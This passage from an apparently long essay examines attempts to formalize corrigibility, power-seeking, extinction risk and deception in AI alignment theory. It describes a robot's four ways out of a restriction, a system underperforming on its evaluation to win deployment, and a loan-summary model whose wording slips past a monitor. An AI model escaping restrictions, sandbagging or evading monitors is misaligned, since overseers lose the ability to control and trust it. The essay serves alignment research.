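Nayebi's definitions are also narrower than the informal idea. The assistant counts as truthful if each of its sentences is true of the situation and its own observations, even if it selects truths that mislead. Nayebi relies on the caution term to block misleading selections that would lead to irreversible outcomes. The switch term compares the chance that the switch works after the assistant's move with the chance if the assistant had done nothing, and penalizes a difference in either direction. Taken literally, it penalizes repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working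 one, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken one.

Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and the abstract limits the solution to the off-switch game. In the discussion, however, Nayebi calls the work the first complete formal corrigibility framework and says corrigibility was previously an "underspecified philosophical ideal". A reader who remembers only the discussion could easily believe Nayebi had formalized the whole informal concept.

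### Harms's attempt to define corrigibility as a whole

In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms argues that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down. On this view, a researcher who formalizes shutdown separately may miss the property that produces all four behaviours. Harms proposed a formal measure of the whole property, but said it "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what he meant.

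The measure begins with a person's power, meaning how much the world responds to the actions she takes based on her values. In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her expected value is 44.5. Subtracting 13.3, the average if her orders came from randomly chosen values, gives her a power of about 31. Perfectly obedient servants raise it to about 57. If they ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite, her power falls to zero, because her actions no longer matter. Harms then scored an AI system by how much it increased people's power, multiplied by how similar their values stayed to what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He knew that this would penalize a system even for changing someone's mind by talking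 about the history of philosophy.

In November 2025 he reported a much worse flaw, which comes from the subtraction in the definition of power. The definition uses two sets of values drawn at random, v and v′, and the person really holds v′. Power is the outcome's score under v when she acts as someone with values v would, minus the outcome's score under v when she acts on her real values, v′.

To see what goes wrong, suppose there are only two possible sets of values. One gives 1 to outcome A and 0 to outcome B, the other gives 0 to A and 1 to B, and both give −10 to a ruined world. An obedient system delivers whatever the person asks for. If v and v′ are the same, the difference is 0, and if they differ, it is 1 − 0 = 1, so the average is 0.5. A destructive system obeys requests that conflict with the person's real values and ruins the world when a request matches them. If v and v′ are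 the same, the difference is −10 − (−10) = 0, and if they differ, it is 1 − (−10) = 11, so the average is 5.5. The destructive system scores eleven times as high as the obedient one, even though it would usually ruin the world, because people usually ask for what they want.

Harms found the flaw while working on a toy problem. He had warned readers in 2024 not to rely on the measure, but the gaps he listed did not include this flaw. As far as he could tell, none of the researchers who had read his work had noticed it, though few had examined the mathematics closely. *0. CAST* now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically". Harms also lost confidence in two of his informal claims, that developers could improve an almost corrigible system in small steps and that they would keep getting useful signs of what was still wrong. He still considers corrigibility a promising goal.

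Manipulation is the hardest part of corrigibility in all this work, and the researchers each replaced it with something easier. Soares and colleagues used actions that sacrifice utility to change the probability that someone presses the shutdown button. Nayebi mainly used false statements, and Harms used any change by the system to a person's values or any reduction in her power. Many cases of manipulation involve no false statement and no button, and it is hard to say in general which changes to someone's values are legitimate.

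### Power-seeking and the number of options

The informal worry about power-seeking is that AI systems with many different goals would all find power useful, and that some might take it from people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make this precise using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

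They took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the definition leaves out because the agent is already there. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

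Suppose an agent can go left to an end state in which it is switched off, or right to a junction that leads to three other end states. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and cares about its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Going right is therefore optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. With n end states on the right, the share is n/(n + 1).

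POWER is a different measure from the share of reward functions that favour a branch. With rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, the switched-off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. This equals the share of reward functions that favour the branch, but the match is a coincidence that comes from using a uniform distribution.

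The general theorem doesn't require independent rewards. It applies to any reward function and covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the four end states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and the 4 lies on the right in 18 of them, or 3/4. Turner and colleagues call a tendency true of "most" reward functions if shuffling favours it in this way. But designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. If they usually made shutdown the best outcome for a misbehaving agent, 3/4 would be a poor guide to what their agents would do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suggest that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

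Turner and colleagues proved results about optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with suitable symmetries, whereas the worry is about trained systems that see only part of the world and may be far from optimal. They say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also say that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others, and the example with four end states has only one agent.

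POWER can also differ from the ordinary idea of power. Under the definition, a lottery ticket buyer has the power to win because some policy picks the winning ticket, even though she can't know which ticket to choose. Optimal policies don't always seek POWER, either. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the extra POWER requires a detour.

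### How people used the result

These limits were in the paper, but people discussing AI risk in public still cited the theorems as formal support for the claim that AI systems would seek power. One critic objected that few of them could have known which environments the theorems covered, and that nobody should cite the paper as proof of a core alignment argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such theorems. He concludes that they don't establish the version of the claim that an argument for human extinction needs. Whether that version holds depends on what the models leave out.

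Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, has become one of its sharper critics. He still thinks it was well written within its scope, but now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. In his view, the paper treats reward as a trained system's goal. But reward adjusts a system's internal workings during training, and the resulting system may not pursue reward at all. A theorem about policies that maximize a reward function therefore need not describe a system trained with that function. Another researcher warned him early on that the model might mislead people, and Turner later called not listening a serious error. The opposing argument is that some training methods provably converge on the optimal policy in the long run, so anyone who expects a design to be safe only because training stops short of that point should explain why.

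In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) blames part of the trouble on suggestive names such as "power-seeking", "optimal" and "reward". He draws on an old memo by Drew McDermott about programmers who name a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. If we rename POWER in the same way, the result in the example becomes "for 3/4 of reward functions, the best of four end states is one of the three on the right". That is true but not alarming, and someone who wants to alarm people with it has to argue separately that those end states resemble control over the world.

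Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to what he calls word games. One reader replied that it would be better to police arguments than language, since people who say "expectation" for a weighted average are rarely confused about it. Turner answered that he had not relied on vocabulary alone, because he had talked to people and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched their words. He also holds that much of the case for accidental catastrophe from AI rests on such word games. Several readers disputed this, and one can accept his point about names without sharing his view of the risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he said that he was more worried about misuse by states, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and people turning AI into agents for large projects.

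### Checking for substitution

A simple way to test for substitution is to list the requirements people stated before the definition existed and mark which ones the definition meets. For corrigibility, these are the requirements Soares and colleagues gave before they introduced the shutdown button.

| An agent should | The five shutdown properties | Utility indifference | Nayebi's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
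| let people switch it off | Yes | Obeys the button, but may cause or prevent a press | Yes, in the off-switch game |
| let people alter it | No | No | No; the human can only approve or switch off |
| not manipulate or deceive people | Only about the button | No | Must say only true sentences |
| repair broken safety measures or report them | No | No | Literal reading penalizes repairing the switch |
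| pass these traits on to new agents | Only obedience to shutdown | No | Yes, by stipulation |

The result of the test depends on which list of properties is used. Nayebi's assistant does very well against the five shutdown properties because most of what it lacks had already been dropped from that list. Someone applying the test should therefore use the earliest and fullest list available.

Even then, the test would have missed the flaw in Harms's measure, because a definition can seem to meet a requirement until someone works out what would maximize the measure. The test can catch an omission, but only a counterexample shows that a definition is wrong about a case it was meant to cover. Harms might also reject the list itself, since he thinks corrigibility is one property and the listed behaviours are its effects.

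### When a narrower version is a good first step

A narrow definition can be the right place to start. Soares and colleagues called their model a toy, reported that no proposal met all five properties, and concluded that the problem was wide open. Their model takes the place of the harder concept only if a reader ignores the "toy" label. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended Turner's earlier results to agents that choose well but not optimally, and even to some that choose partly at random. The newer theorems depend on being able to redirect the agent from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. They apply to trained systems only under further modelling assumptions, but they are much closer to the original worry than the 2019 theorems.

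Wentworth recommends deliberately starting with one use of a concept and formalizing what that use needs. He then suggests repeating this for other uses that are as different as possible, and looking for a definition that unifies the results. He doubts that fewer than three uses are enough, and compares the method to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. A researcher who stops after the first use has formalized only the easier version of the concept.

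A second use of corrigibility would be to let people change an agent's goals. Turner has analysed a simple case in which an agent plans over ten steps and receives a reward that depends only on whether it finishes in state A, B or C. Unless the agent disables correction at the start, people will redirect it to a state of their choice. If they choose A, allowing the correction is optimal only if no other state has a higher reward. For the agent to accept all three corrections, A, B and C must therefore have the same reward. But then every policy is optimal, so the agent is useless for the task.

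Shutdown and alteration thus pose similar problems, since in each case the agent cooperates reliably only if it doesn't care about what people want to control. Soares and colleagues had already suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximization, but they didn't know what could replace it. Nobody has yet unified the two uses in a definition that also covers manipulation. The progress so far consists of results about shutdown buttons and off-switch games, and corrigibility itself remains an open problem.

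## Which models can be solved, and what they leave out

Shutdown-button models and off-switch games leave out most of corrigibility, partly because nobody could prove much about a model that included all of it. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) suggest in *Extinction Risks from AI* that, in general, a model simple enough to solve may be too simple to test the argument it was built to test.

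If they are right, choosing tractable problems could do more damage in alignment than in genetics, because solvable models may represent the danger less well than other models do. In genetics, the genes that were easiest to study were a fairly neutral sample.

Kovarik and colleagues introduce the idea with a dispute about a rocket. Its builder is sure that it will land on the Moon. A critic replies that the rocket is pointed straight at the Moon, which will move before the rocket arrives. They agree to settle the dispute with a model. An accurate model might need differential calculus, which neither of them understands and which may not have been invented yet in their world. A cruder model could still test the critic's argument, but it would have to include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion, and the rocket's travel time. A model with a stationary Moon is easier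 to solve but useless here, because it leaves out the critic's reason for expecting a miss.

A model can have all these features and still mislead. In a model that treats the Moon as a point, for example, any delay makes the rocket miss. The real Moon has a radius of about 1,740 kilometres and moves at about one kilometre per second, so a rocket aimed at where its centre was at launch would still hit it if the trip took less than about 28 minutes. Kovarik and colleagues offer their conditions as a quick way to reject bad models, and they don't claim that a model that passes is good.

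### The hypothesis and its conditions

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik and colleagues study a related but more extreme hypothesis, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law because it concerns only what happens as optimization increases without limit. Real systems might never optimize that hard, so someone who thinks the risk from AI is small can accept the hypothesis. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true.

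They set out one argument for the hypothesis and derive a condition from the reason behind each premise.

| Premise | What an informative model needs |
|---|---|
| A1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect. | NC1. The things people care about, such as "humans" or "harm", are not basic elements of the model. |
| A2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment. | NC2. The agent can modify or dismantle virtually anything. |
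| A3. Taken to the extreme, the disruption kills everyone. | NC3. Some outcomes represent human extinction. |
| A4. Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough agent. | NC4. The model contains at least one of four ways around a restriction. |

The reason for A1 is that ideas like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of fundamental physics. An AI system that maximizes the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. A model can represent that mistake only if it builds both people and pictures out of something simpler. The reason for A2 is that an agent can take almost anything apart for resources. Gather Town, a virtual space for online conferences, fails NC2 because its many parts are inert. The boat-racing game *Coast Runners* fails NC3 because the worst possible outcome in it is a crashed boat.

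For A4, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot told to stay inside a chalk circle that its makers have drawn around it. The robot could talk a person into acting for it, build a helper from its own parts, damage its cameras so that it can't see the chalk, or find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer. To represent these escapes, a model needs, respectively, other agents that respond flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the environment, and dynamics the designer didn't know about. Any one of these four features is enough for NC4.

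Another condition, NC0, applies regardless of the argument. It requires that the model was designed or chosen mainly to represent its subject with reasonable accuracy. Chess meets this condition as a model of the game itself, but not as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms. Without NC0, anyone could make the hypothesis true by declaring that every final position in chess represents human extinction.

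The last condition, FS, requires that an outstanding team of experts be able to find a near-optimal strategy for every goal in a set that people might give the agent, and prove that each strategy is near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes meet this condition, as do some variants of poker, but the real world does not. FS stands for "formally solvable", but Kovarik and colleagues worry that the phrase fits the condition poorly, and they gave the other conditions no descriptive names. This is close to McDermott's advice to use uninformative names like G0034.

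### A model with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between an action labelled "help", after which people flourish, and one labelled "harm", after which everyone is dead. A goal assigns a number to each outcome, and the best strategy is to choose the action whose outcome has the higher number. This solves the model for every possible goal, so the model satisfies FS.

The model fails NC1, because "harm" is a basic element. The designer can write "never choose harm" and be certain that the agent will interpret it correctly. Premise A1 is therefore false in the model, and no theorem about the model can show whether real designers could specify harm. The model also fails NC2 and NC4, because it has nothing to dismantle and the designer can make the agent perfectly safe by deleting one of the two actions.

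If the model's two numbers are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, half of all goals lead to extinction. If the modeller adds a second helpful action, the share falls to a third. With one helpful action and nine harmful ones, it rises to nine tenths. These results can be proved, but they depend on how many helpful and harmful actions the modeller chose to list.

To repair NC1, the modeller has to describe people in simpler terms. For example, the world could be a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each filled or empty, in which certain patterns count as living people. This grid has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer listing a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. A clever proof might avoid the list, but nobody can solve this model just by comparing the options. The model also contains far less detail about people than the smile example requires.

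Kovarik and colleagues expect every condition to add complexity in this way, so a model that meets all of them may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Studying the risk by experiment instead might mean building more and more powerful AI, which would expose people to the risk being studied. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

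They don't prove that the conditions rule out FS. They support the claim with example environments, none of which satisfies FS. But they built most of those examples to show that no condition is redundant, not to find the simplest model that meets all the conditions. The conflict between being informative and being solvable is therefore a plausible conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, the lack of a proof of danger is little evidence for either safety or danger, because a proof would be about as likely to be missing in a dangerous world as in a safe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). This weakens a common reason for calm, that somebody would have proved the danger by now if it existed.

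### Whether an informative model has to be solvable

Kovarik and colleagues give FS a lower status than the other conditions. They write that a model that fails it can't support rigorous theoretical arguments, but that researchers can still run experiments in it. For example, researchers could train agents in a complicated simulated world and count how often the agents break out of their restrictions. Such experiments give evidence about the agents that researchers know how to train, whereas the hypothesis concerns unlimited optimization.

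FS also seems stricter than a rigorous argument requires. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board, and the game can't end in a draw. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one, though the proof doesn't show what it is. Someone could similarly show, without finding the best strategy, that for most goals in some model an agent can always improve on a strategy that leaves people alive. A model that fails FS might therefore still yield a theorem about the hypothesis.

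Another way out is to test the premises in separate models. Kovarik and colleagues allow for this and mention work that fits. For instance, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalized the intuition that leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally. Such a model bears on A2 and A3, and it doesn't have to satisfy NC1 because it can treat the omission as given. Likewise, POWER was meant to capture an incentive, and failing to explain why goals are hard to specify doesn't make it worse for that purpose.

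Results from separate models have to fit together. Suppose one model shows that designers nearly always make mistakes in specifying goals, and another shows that goals with random mistakes nearly always lead to disruption. To conclude that designers' goals will nearly always lead to disruption, we must also assume that their mistakes resemble the random ones. If designers mostly err by making systems too timid, both results can be true while the systems do little harm. In the rocket dispute, this step is easy because the Moon's motion and the rocket's speed can both be related to time. There is no common measure yet for "imperfect goal", and finding one requires clarifying the informal concept that the separate models were supposed to let people avoid.

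Whether a model satisfies FS can also change with time. Kovarik and colleagues include poker among their examples of solvable games, citing a 2015 paper that solved a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The game was the same in 2014, but nobody could have pointed to a solution then. The calculus in the rocket story is another example. Kovarik and colleagues' conclusion refers only to existing methods.

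Better tools won't remove some limits. Kovarik and colleagues list Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, as an environment in which an agent could copy itself. Because the Game of Life can carry out any computation, no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. But better tools may well settle the question for a particular pattern, and FS concerns only a particular set of goals.

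### What AI-written proofs change

The methods available have changed since 2024. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Later, an OpenAI model solved ten major open problems, and the company said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems.

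For Kovarik and colleagues' argument, this means that the "outstanding team of experts" in FS now includes AI systems. Models that were too intricate to analyse in 2024 may now be tractable, and a theorist can try ten versions of a definition where she once had time for one. Researchers can therefore add some of the missing features to their models and still hope to prove something about them.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with deciding whether a definition fits its concept. Many of the new proofs come with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example of what the computer doesn't check. A short piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But the code also allows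 a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Lean would at least reject any proof of that statement. The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, had a similar safeguard. The file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one of those definitions were wrong, the list would probably omit a real group, and the theorem would be false and unprovable.

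This safeguard works because mathematicians already knew what the correct theorem was. Alignment theorists usually don't know in advance which statement about manipulation should be true. Their errors also tend to have the opposite effect. A definition of manipulation that covers too little makes it easier to prove that an agent never manipulates anyone, and Lean will accept the proof. Soares and colleagues' theorem about the shutdown button would pass such a check, although the agent it describes still builds an arm to press the button.

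Translating mathematics into Lean is error-prone even when the theorems already have exact statements and proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested AI systems on such theorems, and its methods raised the share of Claude Code's translations that kept the original meaning from 41.9% to 79.8%. Further gains are likely, but someone defining "deception" has no exact original to compare the definition with.

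Tools can reduce how much people have to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes software that starts from chosen theorems and discards whatever matters only to their proofs, which leaves the definitions that could change what the theorems mean. A person then reviews those definitions. In the finite groups project, the crucial definitions make up about 2% of the imported code. This division of labour could suit alignment theory, where the definitions are often short and the dispute is about whether they are the right ones.

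### Proof as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians have also disputed what solving a problem shows. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on September 11, twenty-five Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. An AI system can now supply the solution without the rest of that process.

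The medallists' point about evidence also applies to formalization. When a theorem about corrigibility took a person months of work, it was some evidence that the person had thought hard about corrigibility. A theorem that costs a few dollars to produce can be just as true, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has thought hard about the concept.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from attempting problems. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered along the way that repeated differences of nth powers eventually equal the constant n!. For cubes, the first differences are 1, 7, 19, 37, the second are 6, 12, 18, and the third are always 6. He declined to sign because some mathematicians, himself included, care more about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end.

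Others questioned how much understanding mathematicians had required before AI. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replies that universities had been rewarding papers over understanding for decades before AI became good at producing papers. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving academic credit for explanations of why an idea is natural to try.

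In alignment, whether anyone needs to understand a proof depends on what the theorem is for. An engineer who needs to know whether a design shuts down when its off switch is pressed can rely on a proof that nobody has read, provided she understands the theorem and its assumptions. Someone who wants to know whether "manipulation" refers to one thing or several needs to understand why the attempted definitions fail. The counterexamples to utility indifference were useful because they helped explain why that approach fails, which a list of proved theorems would not have done.

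### AI-written results in alignment theory

AI systems are already proving theorems that alignment researchers want. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of a text. People supplied the problem and the criteria for an acceptable answer. The work is meant to support research on how such models work internally. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, is investing heavily in automation and expects theoretical work to allow more automation.

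The clearest case so far is Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell's work on natural latents, a proposed formalization of the idea that different observers will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. An adequate account of this idea would bear directly on premise A1, since it might show how concepts like "human" relate to physics.

Suppose two people record the same coin flip in separate notebooks, each full of unrelated doodles. The coin flip is a natural latent of the two notebooks because it accounts for everything they have in common and a reader can recover it from either one. A stochastic natural latent may also contain irrelevant randomness, such as a die roll that appears in neither notebook, while a deterministic one may not. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, at least approximately, a deterministic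 one exists to a comparable approximation.

In the version that Lorell eventually proved, X and Y are the two observations and V is any latent variable. The theorem states that some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y | V) + I(V;X | Y) + I(V;Y | X)],

where C is the same constant in every case. The terms with I are mutual information given a third variable, and H(Γ | X) is the average number of bits needed to communicate Γ to someone who knows X. If V is the coin flip together with the die roll, everything on the right is zero. Choosing Γ to be the coin flip alone makes everything on the left zero too. Keeping the die would have added log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits to each of the two H terms.

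In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025 after working on the problem for most of four months. Two other researchers found an invalid step, and nobody could repair it. In 2026 Lorell spent about a month experimenting with language models and obtained a Lean proof with the constant C = 1771. Other people working with AI systems then reduced C to below 7, and a computer calculation showed that it must be greater than 2.

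The theorem very probably matches the original conjecture, because it passed an unusually good check. Another researcher had written a separate Lean version of the conjecture by hand before the proof appeared, and the proof carried over to that version with a little extra code. The proof doesn't show whether natural latents capture the concepts that people actually use. It also brought little understanding at first. Lorell considered it too ugly to write out in prose and hoped that a simpler proof would show why the theorem is true.

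The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* offers another target for automated proof. Gowers had suggested informally that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, turned this idea into an exact conjecture in a restricted setting. A proof or counterexample would settle the conjecture, but people would still have to judge what the result implies about Gowers's principle outside that setting.

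AI systems can work on problems like these because someone has already stated them exactly. This may make researchers even more likely to work on concepts that already have definitions. One of the people who improved the natural latents result said they had spent a great many tokens on it, though they doubted it mattered much to the wider research programme. The problem was precise, hard and fun, and progress was easy to see because the constant in the result got smaller.

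## What happens to ideas that resist formalization

According to the third step of the selection argument, failed attempts at formalization and untried concepts leave little record. Theorists lose little by forgetting these concepts if only confused ones resist definition, but they may lose a great deal if a clear and useful idea can resist definition for decades.

### Whether clear ideas must have definitions

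Adam Shimi warned against obsessive formalization. In a discussion with him on an alignment forum, a commenter argued that someone who is truly no longer confused about a concept should need little more effort to formalize it. If they try and fail, they may understand it less well than they think. The commenter borrowed a test from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is whether you understand a property well enough to write a computer program that has it. Nobody has to use the program, because its purpose is to check your understanding. On this view, good research will produce many definitions that look premature or unnecessary.

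Shimi agreed that anyone who had completely deconfused a concept could write it down as a mathematical model. But he thought that people clear up a concept for some purpose, which determines how exact they need to be. Building a property into a program requires an exact definition, but many other uses don't. He listed several ideas that had been valuable in alignment without a formal definition, including deception, myopia (roughly, caring only about the near future) and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

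In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Shimi wrote that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in the comments that Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality had achieved deconfusion and was more than a formalization. Shimi replied that MIRI researchers had since questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even a theory as well grounded as his might not be the right one.

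Shimi and the commenter both accepted that people can formalize any concept they have completely cleared up. But a concept nobody has formalized may still be clear, because the necessary mathematics may not exist yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of attempts to formalize a muddled concept fail, while attempts on a clear concept fail 20% of the time if the right tools exist and 90% of the time if they don't. With the tools, a failure is almost five times as probable if the concept is muddled (a likelihood ratio of 95/20). Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.06, so a failure is almost no evidence that the concept is muddled. The commenter's warning sign is therefore useful only to someone who knows whether the right tools exist.

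### How deception acquired a definition

Logicians had proposed formal definitions of deception well before Shimi put it on his list. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews several. In one, a speaker offers evidence he believes, intending the listener to infer from it something the speaker doesn't believe. According to the review, this definition lacks several elements of deception, and a broader one is flawed because it omits the evidence.

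In 2023 Francis Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition meant for AI systems. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams whose arrows show how chance events, agents' decisions and agents' utilities affect one another. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

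1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. To test this, we imagine that another action is guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If that action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome.

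Suppose a dealer is selling a car whose engine is about to fail. He truthfully tells a customer that the car passed its last inspection, and she buys it. He intends the purchase, because he would be just as happy to say nothing if she were certain to buy the car anyway. She acts as though the engine were sound, and would have walked away if she had seen that it wasn't. He doesn't act as though it were sound, since he would never drive the car himself. He has therefore deceived her without saying anything false. Nayebi's assistant could do the same and still count as truthful.

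Starace and Soule built a game character designed to mislead other AI agents, and 95.8% of its successful deceptions relied on misdirection rather than fabrication. A monitor that checked only for false statements would have missed nearly all of them.

The definition leaves out harm that an agent foresees but doesn't intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed the account of intention and illustrated it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

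A news app could mislead people in the same way. Suppose it picks frightening crime stories because they get clicks, and readers wrongly conclude that burglaries are rising and buy alarms. The app gains nothing from these purchases, so it doesn't intend them. It does intend the clicks, but people would click whatever the burglary rate, so their clicks don't show what they believe about the rate. By the 2023 definition, the app has not deceived its readers about burglaries, even if it takes the effect on them into account when choosing stories.

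Failed attempts don't count either, because the target has to end up believing something false. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe an AI system that misunderstands its own evaluation. It has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It earns 1 if a human deploys it and −1 if not. It thinks the human sees only its performance and will deploy it only if it looks weak, so it always performs weakly. In fact, the human can see its true capabilities and is testing its honesty. Whenever its capabilities are high, the human catches it and refuses to deploy it. On average it earns

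0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

whereas an honest system would earn 1. The human never believes anything false, so no deception takes place, though any evaluator would want to know what the system had tried to do. Earlier games of this kind could not represent the situation, because they assumed that every agent had correct beliefs about the game. Foxabbott and colleagues extended the framework to allow for mistaken ones.

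The 2023 definition also covers cases that some researchers want to exclude. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which an agent acts because of the effect the action will have on someone's beliefs. They contrast this with a dog that whines at the door. Its owner lets it out, thinking it needs the toilet, but it plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, which would not be strategic deception. It would still meet all three of the definition's conditions if it preferred not to whine when it was sure of being let out.

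It is hard to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart in AI systems. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just acquired a habit of wording. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the clear examples they would need to test a deception detector. To label an example, someone has to say what the model believes and wants, and there may be no definite answer.

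Others have tried to do without intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites Ward's 2023 paper but leaves intent out, because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *AI Deception* (2025) offers a rival formal definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. The news app could count as deceptive if frightened readers open it more often, whatever its reason for choosing the stories. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that an earlier behavioural definition may be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to show why a model misled someone.

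This history gives each side of the forum discussion some support. Trying to formalize deception exposed a disagreement about whether it requires intent, which is easy to overlook when people use the word informally. But researchers had recognized the danger and started work without settling that question. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Someone building a detector has to decide whether the dog and the news app count as deception, but someone warning that an AI system might mislead its overseers does not.

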